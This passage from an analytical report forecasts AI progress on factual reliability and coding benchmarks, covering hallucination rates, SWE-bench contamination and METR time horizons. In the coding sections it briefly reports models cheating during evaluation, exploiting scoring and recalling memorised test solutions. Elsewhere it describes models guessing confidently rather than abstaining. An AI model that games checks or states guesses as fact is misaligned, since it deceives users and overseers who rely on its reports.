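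If the next generation arrives a year after Astra and the test conditions stay the same, this range implies a score of 76 to 90%, or a gain of 12 to 26 points. If 5% of the questions are faulty, the gain falls to 11 to 23 points. The same progress would add only 2 or 3 points to Astra's GPQA score, even if no GPQA question were faulty.

Results from the first months after Astra fit this forecast. 75 days after Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least 4 points higher on HLE-Diamond, a rate of at least 0.9 log-odds a year. That is a short period, and part of the improvement could come from better use of inference compute. The forecast range would probably be too low for a new mathematics test, given how quickly models improved on FrontierMath.

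These figures assume that the combined progress from compute and methods continues at its recent rate. Slower compute growth could instead reduce the gain in log-odds by a third, as in the example where compute growth halves but methods keep improving. Astra's successor would then still improve visibly, by about 8 to 20 points, depending on the rate and the number of faulty questions.

The balance between knowledge and reasoning could matter more than the average rate. Pretraining seems to supply most of a model's knowledge, so slower pretraining growth might limit gains on the knowledge half of the test while reinforcement learning continued to improve scores on the reasoning half. If Astra's successor still scored 50% on the knowledge questions, a perfect score on reasoning would raise its total to only 75%.

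## Gains in factual reliability

A model becomes more reliable if it recalls more facts, or if it more often declines to answer instead of guessing. Recall of rare facts depends heavily on pretraining, so slower compute growth is more likely to limit recall than most other abilities. How often a model declines to answer depends mainly on what developers reward, and web search can supply much of what the model fails to recall.

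### Recall, false statements and abstention

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. To count hallucinations, evaluators ask questions with short, checkable answers and note whether the model is right, is wrong or declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, use three scores:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

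hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions without a correct answer

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Accuracy measures recall, and the hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining on the questions it fails to get right. Neither gives the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, which, as TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* pointed out, doesn't mean that 91% of its answers were false. Its accuracy was 54%, so it gave false answers to 91% of the other 46%, or about 42% of all questions.

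The table shows three imaginary models that each face 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 400 | 200 | 400 | 40% | 33% | 20 |
| New model that guesses | 500 | 300 | 200 | 50% | 60% | 20 |
| New model that abstains | 480 | 80 | 440 | 48% | 15% | 40 |

The guessing model recalls more than the old one but also makes 100 more false statements. The abstaining model loses 20 correct answers but avoids 220 false ones.

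Claude Fable 5.1 is a real example of the first kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly therefore each rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the index stayed at 43.

A low hallucination rate can be as misleading as high accuracy. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

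### Results on SimpleQA

OpenAI created SimpleQA in 2024 because models were scoring near the maximum on older tests of factual recall. It has 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts, such as where a particular biologist got an undergraduate degree. The SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leaves open whether models that give better short answers also make fewer errors in long ones.

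The question set had flaws, including wrong answers in the key and 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, therefore reduced it to 1,000 checked questions. These are their results without web search:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No answer | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | −28.2 |
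| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | −19.7 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −50.5 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | −5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because the Google team preferred questions that GPT-4o and two other older models had answered wrongly.

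GPT-5's factual recall was no better than o3's and worse than that of GPT-4.5, an older model with a larger pretraining run. OpenAI's announcement listed GPT-4.5's accuracy on the original SimpleQA as 62.5%, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1. GPT-5 scored about 50% on the same questions, although its ECI score is 12 points higher than GPT-4.5's.

### Results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, and their prompt includes the instruction that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. Some figures in the table follow from the formulas above, and the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are approximate.

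| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 91% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 49% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 92% | 39% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
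| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so Fable 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 is probably larger than the table shows. Training on leaked questions is unlikely to explain high scores in general, because 86 models did about equally well on the published and the secret questions when the new version launched.

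The accuracy of OpenAI's models rose from 39% with GPT-5 to about 62% with GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, a gain of 0.9 in log-odds per year. Anthropic's models gained about 1.2 per year from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1. More recent training data can explain little of these gains, because fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts that first became public in 2025.

Recall in OpenAI's models has roughly followed pretraining. It was higher in GPT-4.5 than in GPT-5, then rose quickly in 2026 as pretraining loss improved.

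### Why o3 hallucinated more than o1

The best-known case of a newer model hallucinating more comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of questions about people. Between the reasoning model o1 and its successor o3, accuracy rose from 47% to 59%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 16% to 33% (results reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* explains that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more accurate claims and more false ones. The accuracy and hallucination rates fit this explanation if both are shares of all questions, since o1 then answered 63 questions out of 100 and o3 answered 92. Of the 29 additional answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. So o3 could answer more questions correctly than o1, but it also answered many on which it should have abstained.

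A likely cause is reinforcement learning, because guessing carries no penalty if a wrong answer earns the same reward as no answer. OpenAI found only a minor effect on SimpleQA, so the size of the increase on PersonQA is a poor guide to results on other tests.

The smaller o4-mini did worse than both on PersonQA, with 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate. This was mainly because it lacked knowledge, which OpenAI had expected given its size.

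### Why recall depends on pretraining

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from rules it has learned, but it can recall a drummer's birthday only if the date appeared in its training data and its parameters retained it. Larger pretraining runs help with both, because more text contains more rare facts and repeats them more often, and a model with more parameters can store more of them. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code adds few such facts.

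Among open-weight models, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive relation between the number of parameters and accuracy, but no consistent relation between size and the hallucination rate. When Claude Fable 5 set a new record for accuracy in June 2026, Artificial Analysis used the accuracy result to suggest that the model could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

Neither source gives the gain per tenfold increase in parameters or compute, but GPT-4.5 allows a rough estimate. It used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its log-odds of a correct answer on SimpleQA are 0.99 higher than GPT-4o's. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1 to the log-odds, a model that recalls 50% of the answers would recall 73% with ten times the compute and 88% with a hundred times. This estimate relies on a single pair of models that also differ in data and methods,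 and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training compute.

Reasoning seems to help as well. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 scored 12 points (0.48 in log-odds) higher than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in the same month. Only 3.7% of the questions require reasoning, such as calculating the time between two dates, and 7.3% take several steps, so most of the gain must have another source. Longer thinking may help a model retrieve facts it has stored, or o3 may have started from a pretrained model that had stored more facts. But reasoning didn't make up for small size, since o4-mini recalled less than GPT-4o.

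### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave an influential explanation of hallucinations in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). One part covers pretraining and the other covers what comes after it.

A pretrained model that always answers will inevitably make some errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. The share of these facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others the model has had little or no chance to learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect such a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More compute reduces these errors only to the extent that it lets the model train on more text or retain more of what it reads.

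The model could still decline to answer, but most benchmarks discourage that. Suppose it has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* quotes OpenAI's summary that most evaluations encourage "guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty".

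The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses k points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). In AA-Omniscience, k is 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 9 would raise the threshold to 90%.

Models rank differently depending on how they are scored. SimpleQA's usual score combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions. On this measure, Haas and colleagues ranked GPT-4o above Claude Opus 4, although GPT-4o gave almost four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 is 31 points ahead.

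Models can also learn to abstain with only a modest loss of correct answers. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 Mini's share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its share of wrong answers was 50 points lower. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, and o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

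### After a benchmark began to penalise guesses

AA-Omniscience has penalised wrong answers since November 2025, but companies responded very differently. Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead at launch mainly by recalling more facts, with accuracy 14 points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave about half as many wrong answers, which doubled its index score even though its accuracy was almost the same. Two versions of Gemini 4 now have hallucination rates of 4%.

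OpenAI's rate has both risen and fallen. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5.1 had a positive index with an accuracy of no more than 39%, which implies a rate below about 64%. The rate was higher in 2026, at 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was also 4 points higher than Sol's, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). By the formulas, fewer wrong answers account for more than four fifths of Astra's gain over Sol on the index.

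Anthropic started with some of the lowest rates, but its rates went against the trend and rose. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that the rate rose by 14 points to 50% with Opus 5, even though better recall raised the index by 7 points.

This only partly supports Kalai's explanation. Claude models often abstained when most benchmarks still rewarded guessing, so developers could resist the incentive. GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed despite a penalty and an explicit instruction to abstain. The behavior a company rewards in its own training probably matters more than how one public benchmark counts errors.

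The comparison between the two Gemini models shows that false answers can fall by almost half in a single update without any improvement in recall, so this part of reliability can improve without a larger pretraining run.

### Errors in everyday use

Benchmarks of obscure facts exaggerate how often a typical user sees a false statement. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. On these prompts, with web search enabled, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and with longer thinking they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. GPT-5 with longer thinking also made about a sixth as many false claims as o3 on two sets of open-ended questions.

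These are large improvements for a model with no better recall than o3, but they did not carry over to every setting. GPT-5 still had an 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

Progress since then has been uneven. According to OpenAI figures reported in AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the share of responses with at least one major error when the models thought for longer rose from 7.3% with GPT-5 to 8.8% with GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% with GPT-5.2. That is a third lower than GPT-5.1 but only a fifth lower than GPT-5. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that the faster GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts.

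OpenAI's published figure for GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence. On an internal hallucination benchmark, Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed these scores to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card hardly describes the test and omits even the number of questions.

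The benchmark may measure how accurately models describe their own capabilities rather than their world knowledge. OpenAI listed it under alignment and wrote that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two scores.

### How far search replaces recall

With search, a model has to find a fact and read it correctly instead of remembering it. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools, the models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. If the answer is easy to find, search can therefore eliminate a difference in recall that might otherwise take several times the compute to remove.

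Google's FACTS benchmarks give a less extreme picture. One of them tests recall without search, using questions that many people ask and that Wikipedia can answer, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains. Another tests how well models find and combine information on the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores:

| Model | Without search | With search |
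|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the best and worst of these models is 46 points without search and 11 with it. The two tests use different questions, so comparing the columns doesn't directly measure what search adds. Claude's low score without search is probably also due to how often it declines to answer. Still, a model's stored knowledge seems to matter much less once it can look things up.

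Newer models have little left to gain on some search tests. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information online, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, but its score was only 0.13 higher in log-odds.

A model that can search still needs recall to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about an "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that hasn't learned this meaning may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. A model that misjudges its own knowledge may also fail to search when it should.

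### The expected gain

The next table uses these results to estimate how a successor released a year after GPT-6 Astra would do on the original AA-Omniscience questions without search. Models have recently improved by 0.9 in log-odds a year. Halving that rate is a fairly pessimistic assumption, since better data and methods could partly make up for slower growth in pretraining compute.

| Case | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, share of all questions |
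|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 51% | 19% |
| Recall improves at the recent rate | 80% | 51% | 10% |
| Recall improves half as fast | 72% | 51% | 14% |
| Same recall, abstention as good as Gemini 4's | 62% | 4% | 2% |

Slower progress would reduce the expected gain in accuracy by 8 points, or nearly half. It would affect false statements much less than better abstention could. The last row is a best case, because a more cautious model would also withhold some correct answers. Gemini 4's rate also comes from the newer question set. But even if accuracy fell to 50%, a model with a hallucination rate of 4% would answer only 2% of questions falsely.

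The recent rate may also be too low. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the harder version two months after Astra's release, so a successor scoring 80% a year later would not be unusual.

When a model has web search, the difference between 72% and 80% recall would matter mainly for facts that are hard to find online and for claims the model doesn't check. Recall matters more when a model works offline, or when looking up every detail would be too slow or expensive.

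## Gains in coding

Coding models have gone from writing single functions to changing large software projects, and evaluators have repeatedly had to replace their tests. If current trends hold, the top score on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the hardest tests, should rise from 49% to about 60% in six months and 70% in a year. Models should also be able to complete software tasks roughly 3 to 4 times as long in six months and 7 to 17 times as long in a year. Gains in everyday software work will probably be smaller, because the tests leave out much of what makes that work difficult.

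### From single functions to real projects

The standard early test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The model receives a function's name and a description of what it should do, writes the code, and passes if the code gives the right results on a few test cases. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-3.5 solved 48%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-4o 90%, so by mid-2024 there was little room for scores on the test to improve.

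SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Many of the original problems were unclear or had faulty tests, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor. Its scores below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

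| Model | HumanEval | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 67% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 30.7% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 38.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 74.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 80.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's models gained 1.9 in log-odds in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or about 1.5 a year. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, gained only 0.3 over GPT-4o.

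### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the test were responsible for the small gain, OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws.

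Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a model that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. Another problem's description covered one issue with a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

Some of the solutions were also in the models' training data, because the projects are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

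OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and stopped reporting them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of such exposure.

Later results support this conclusion. If the 82 flawed problems were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6% (418 out of 500). Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. It must therefore have passed at least 50 of the flawed problems, by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering them.

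### Changes a maintainer would accept

A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test, for example because it duplicates existing code or alters unrelated files. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presented a benchmark that measures whether maintainers would merge a model's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

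The maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and less serious matters such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. The overall score is the average across solutions, so it can be lower than the share of solutions that are acceptable. For example, if 60% of solutions pass every blocker and those earn 75% of the points on average, the overall score is 45%.

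In one task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The output was the same, but a later change to the function would have affected only those first lines, so the solution failed a blocker.

The current version has larger tasks from more projects. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1 and that tasks have 43% more blockers. Some blockers check for thoroughness, such as whether a bug is fixed everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The table gives each model's best score. Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the others come from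 Cognition.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The top score on version 1.1 barely rose in 2026, from 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 54.6% for Opus 5.5 several months later. Differences between models are much larger on version 2.0. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 1.36 in log-odds on that version, about three times its lead of 0.42 on version 1.1.

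How large a new model's improvement looks therefore depends greatly on the test. OpenAI published these scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model about two months older:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 47.5% | 53.3% | 0.23 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% | 0.87 |

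The FrontierCode gain may be slightly too high, because OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code that a maintainer would merge. Still, Astra's odds of success more than doubled on the last two tests, while someone who looked only at DeepSWE would see hardly any improvement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon avoids some of these problems by measuring the difficulty of a task in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

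1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts each task six times with the tools it needs. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
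4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(H / t)

H is the 50% time horizon, t is the length of the task and β is the steepness of the curve. When a task is as long as H, the log-odds of success are 0, which is a 50% chance. Each halving of the task's length adds β to the log-odds.

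Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 14 hours at 50% and 1 hour at 80%. Because 14 hours is 3.8 doublings of 1 hour and an 80% chance has log-odds of 1.39, β is about 0.36. The curve then predicts these results:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 7 hours | 59% |
| 14 hours | 50% |
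| 28 hours | 41% |

The model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring 80% reliability shortens the time horizon 14-fold. The 80% figure is usually more relevant for work that is hard to check or where failure has serious consequences.

A time horizon of 14 hours means that the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 14 hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

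### Time horizons since GPT-4

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the measurements using 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take people at least eight hours. The table uses the updated values, the last of which comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
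| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

With the new set of tasks, the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 61-fold instead of 26-fold, and the average doubling time between the two models falls from 187 days to 148.

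From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, or 3.6-fold a year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (interval 107 to 161), or 6.9-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, or about 17-fold a year, though this estimate rests on fewer models. The old tasks give a doubling time of 109 days for the same period.

Mythos Preview fits the fastest of these trends. Its time horizon of 16 hours is three times that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about four and a half months earlier. That implies a doubling time of 85 days, but the uncertainty in the Mythos estimate alone is consistent with anything from 40 to 200 days.

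The model's time horizon is uncertain because METR has too few hard tasks. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had no value for GPT-5.5 at that point, and it attributes such gaps to limited capacity and a policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are stronger on other measures, so the same tasks would measure their limits even less reliably.

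Longer tasks are expensive to create. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

Scores on older tests can't substitute for better measurements. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Mythos Preview noted that its SWE-bench Verified score implied a time horizon 5.7 times that of Opus 4.6, or about 80 hours, which is well above even the upper end of METR's interval. A few extra points near the top of a flawed test can make an improvement look much larger than it is.

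### Why coding gained so much from reinforcement learning

Coding suits reinforcement learning because, as Epoch AI notes, a computer can easily check the results. Public projects also supply a huge number of past bugs with known fixes for models to practise on. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to focus on coding, and they use the resulting models in their own research.

Cognition's SWE-2 provides an unusually direct measure of what further training adds. Cognition made it by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had already received extensive reinforcement learning for coding. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the score rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These are gains of 0.23 and 0.32 in log-odds, achieved without pretraining a model from scratch.

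The gain also carried over to FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released after SWE-2. SWE-2 scored 6 points higher than Kimi K3 on it, but fell behind Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, which it had beaten on version 1.1. Some of its earlier advantage was probably specific to the kinds of tasks in the older version. Cognition makes both the model and the benchmark, but this result does not favor its own model.

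The drawback of an automatic reward is that a model learns whatever the checker rewards. If the checker only runs tests, training doesn't reward the model for keeping code readable or avoiding unnecessary changes, and it can even teach the model to cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases in which GPT-5 cheated during evaluation.

### How far real work lags behind

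METR rejects the idea that an 8-hour time horizon would let AI automate all jobs, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that posts about METR's chart often imply that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly described and can be scored by a computer. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

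Lu and colleagues cite METR experiments in which models with high scores on earlier benchmarks often produced changes that maintainers would have rejected. Scores from June 2026 are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which only requires code to pass the tests, but 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks of the original FrontierCode. Those tasks may also be harder in other ways, so code quality may not explain the whole difference.

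Incomplete instructions make work even harder. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task specifies exactly which features a program needs, which it can leave out and how much faster than an existing program it must be. Real requests are rarely this precise. FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and a model has to infer the rest from the project. Cognition finds that models still struggle to work out what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of a change.

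The best-known developer study is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is now a poor guide to the size of the benefit, because the best models then had time horizons of about an hour. METR's more recent pilot, in which people with Claude Fable 5 reached a result 1.8 times as fast as people with an older model, suggests that the benefit has grown a lot. The trial is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates, as Todd does with Anthropic's staff surveys.

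Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* cites a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 completed a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This example may not be typical of coding work, because Anthropic chose it for a product launch and migrations suit models unusually well. The goal is clear, and existing tests can show whether the program still works.

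This evidence suggests that real-world performance is lower than most scores imply, but it doesn't show slower improvement. The original FrontierCode was designed to measure whether a maintainer would accept the work. On its 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, a gain of 1.0 in log-odds. The gain between the same models on SWE-bench Pro was only 0.6.

### The next six and twelve months

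FrontierCode 2.0 is only weeks old, so the rate of improvement on it can only be estimated roughly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, which is 0.25 higher in log-odds than GPT-6 Astra, released 67 days earlier. That is a rate of 1.4 a year. Version 1.1 gives a much lower estimate. Its top score rose by just 0.04 between June and October. Version 2.0 spreads models about three times as far apart, so the equivalent rise there is about 0.14, or 0.4 a year.

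The time-horizon curve offers a rough check. If the curve keeps its shape, each doubling of the time horizon adds β, about 0.36, to the log-odds on a task of fixed length. A year contains 1.9 doublings at the long-run rate and 4.1 at the rate since 2024, which gives gains of 0.7 to 1.5. A central estimate of 0.9 a year for FrontierCode is therefore reasonable. Starting from 49.1%, the scores would be:

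| Gain in log-odds per year | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 70% |
| 1.4 | 66% | 80% |

These figures assume that the tasks and scoring stay the same and that few tasks are faulty. If faulty tasks made 10% of the points impossible to earn, a gain of 0.9 would bring the score to about 67% after a year instead of 70%.

The time horizon forecast starts from 16 hours in April 2026, when Mythos Preview was announced, and assumes that the best models have stayed on trend since.

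| Doubling time | December 2026 | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend for 2019–2025) | 38 hours | 72 hours | 137 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 58 hours | 152 hours | 397 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 105 hours | 438 hours | 1,810 hours |

After a year, the results range from about three and a half to about 45 weeks of human work, assuming 40-hour weeks. The starting point is also uncertain. Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos Preview from its results on Anthropic's own capability index, which would make every figure in the table 2.5 times as large.

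The two faster trends deserve more weight because Mythos Preview was close to the fastest one and the best models' ECI scores have since stayed at or above trend. But the estimate since 2024 includes the arrival of reasoning models, which may have been a one-time gain. All three rows also rest on the assumption that slower compute growth does not lengthen the doubling time.

People also disagree about whether longer tasks require the same skills as shorter ones. Todd reports that many people expect the time horizon to grow ever faster, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on Todd's article objects that a junior developer who can complete a feature over several weeks is not automatically able to direct a million-line project for years. If the commenter is right, a time horizon of hundreds of hours would show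 that a model can finish long, well-defined tasks, but people would still have to decide what to build and how its parts should fit together.

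## Estimating the next jump

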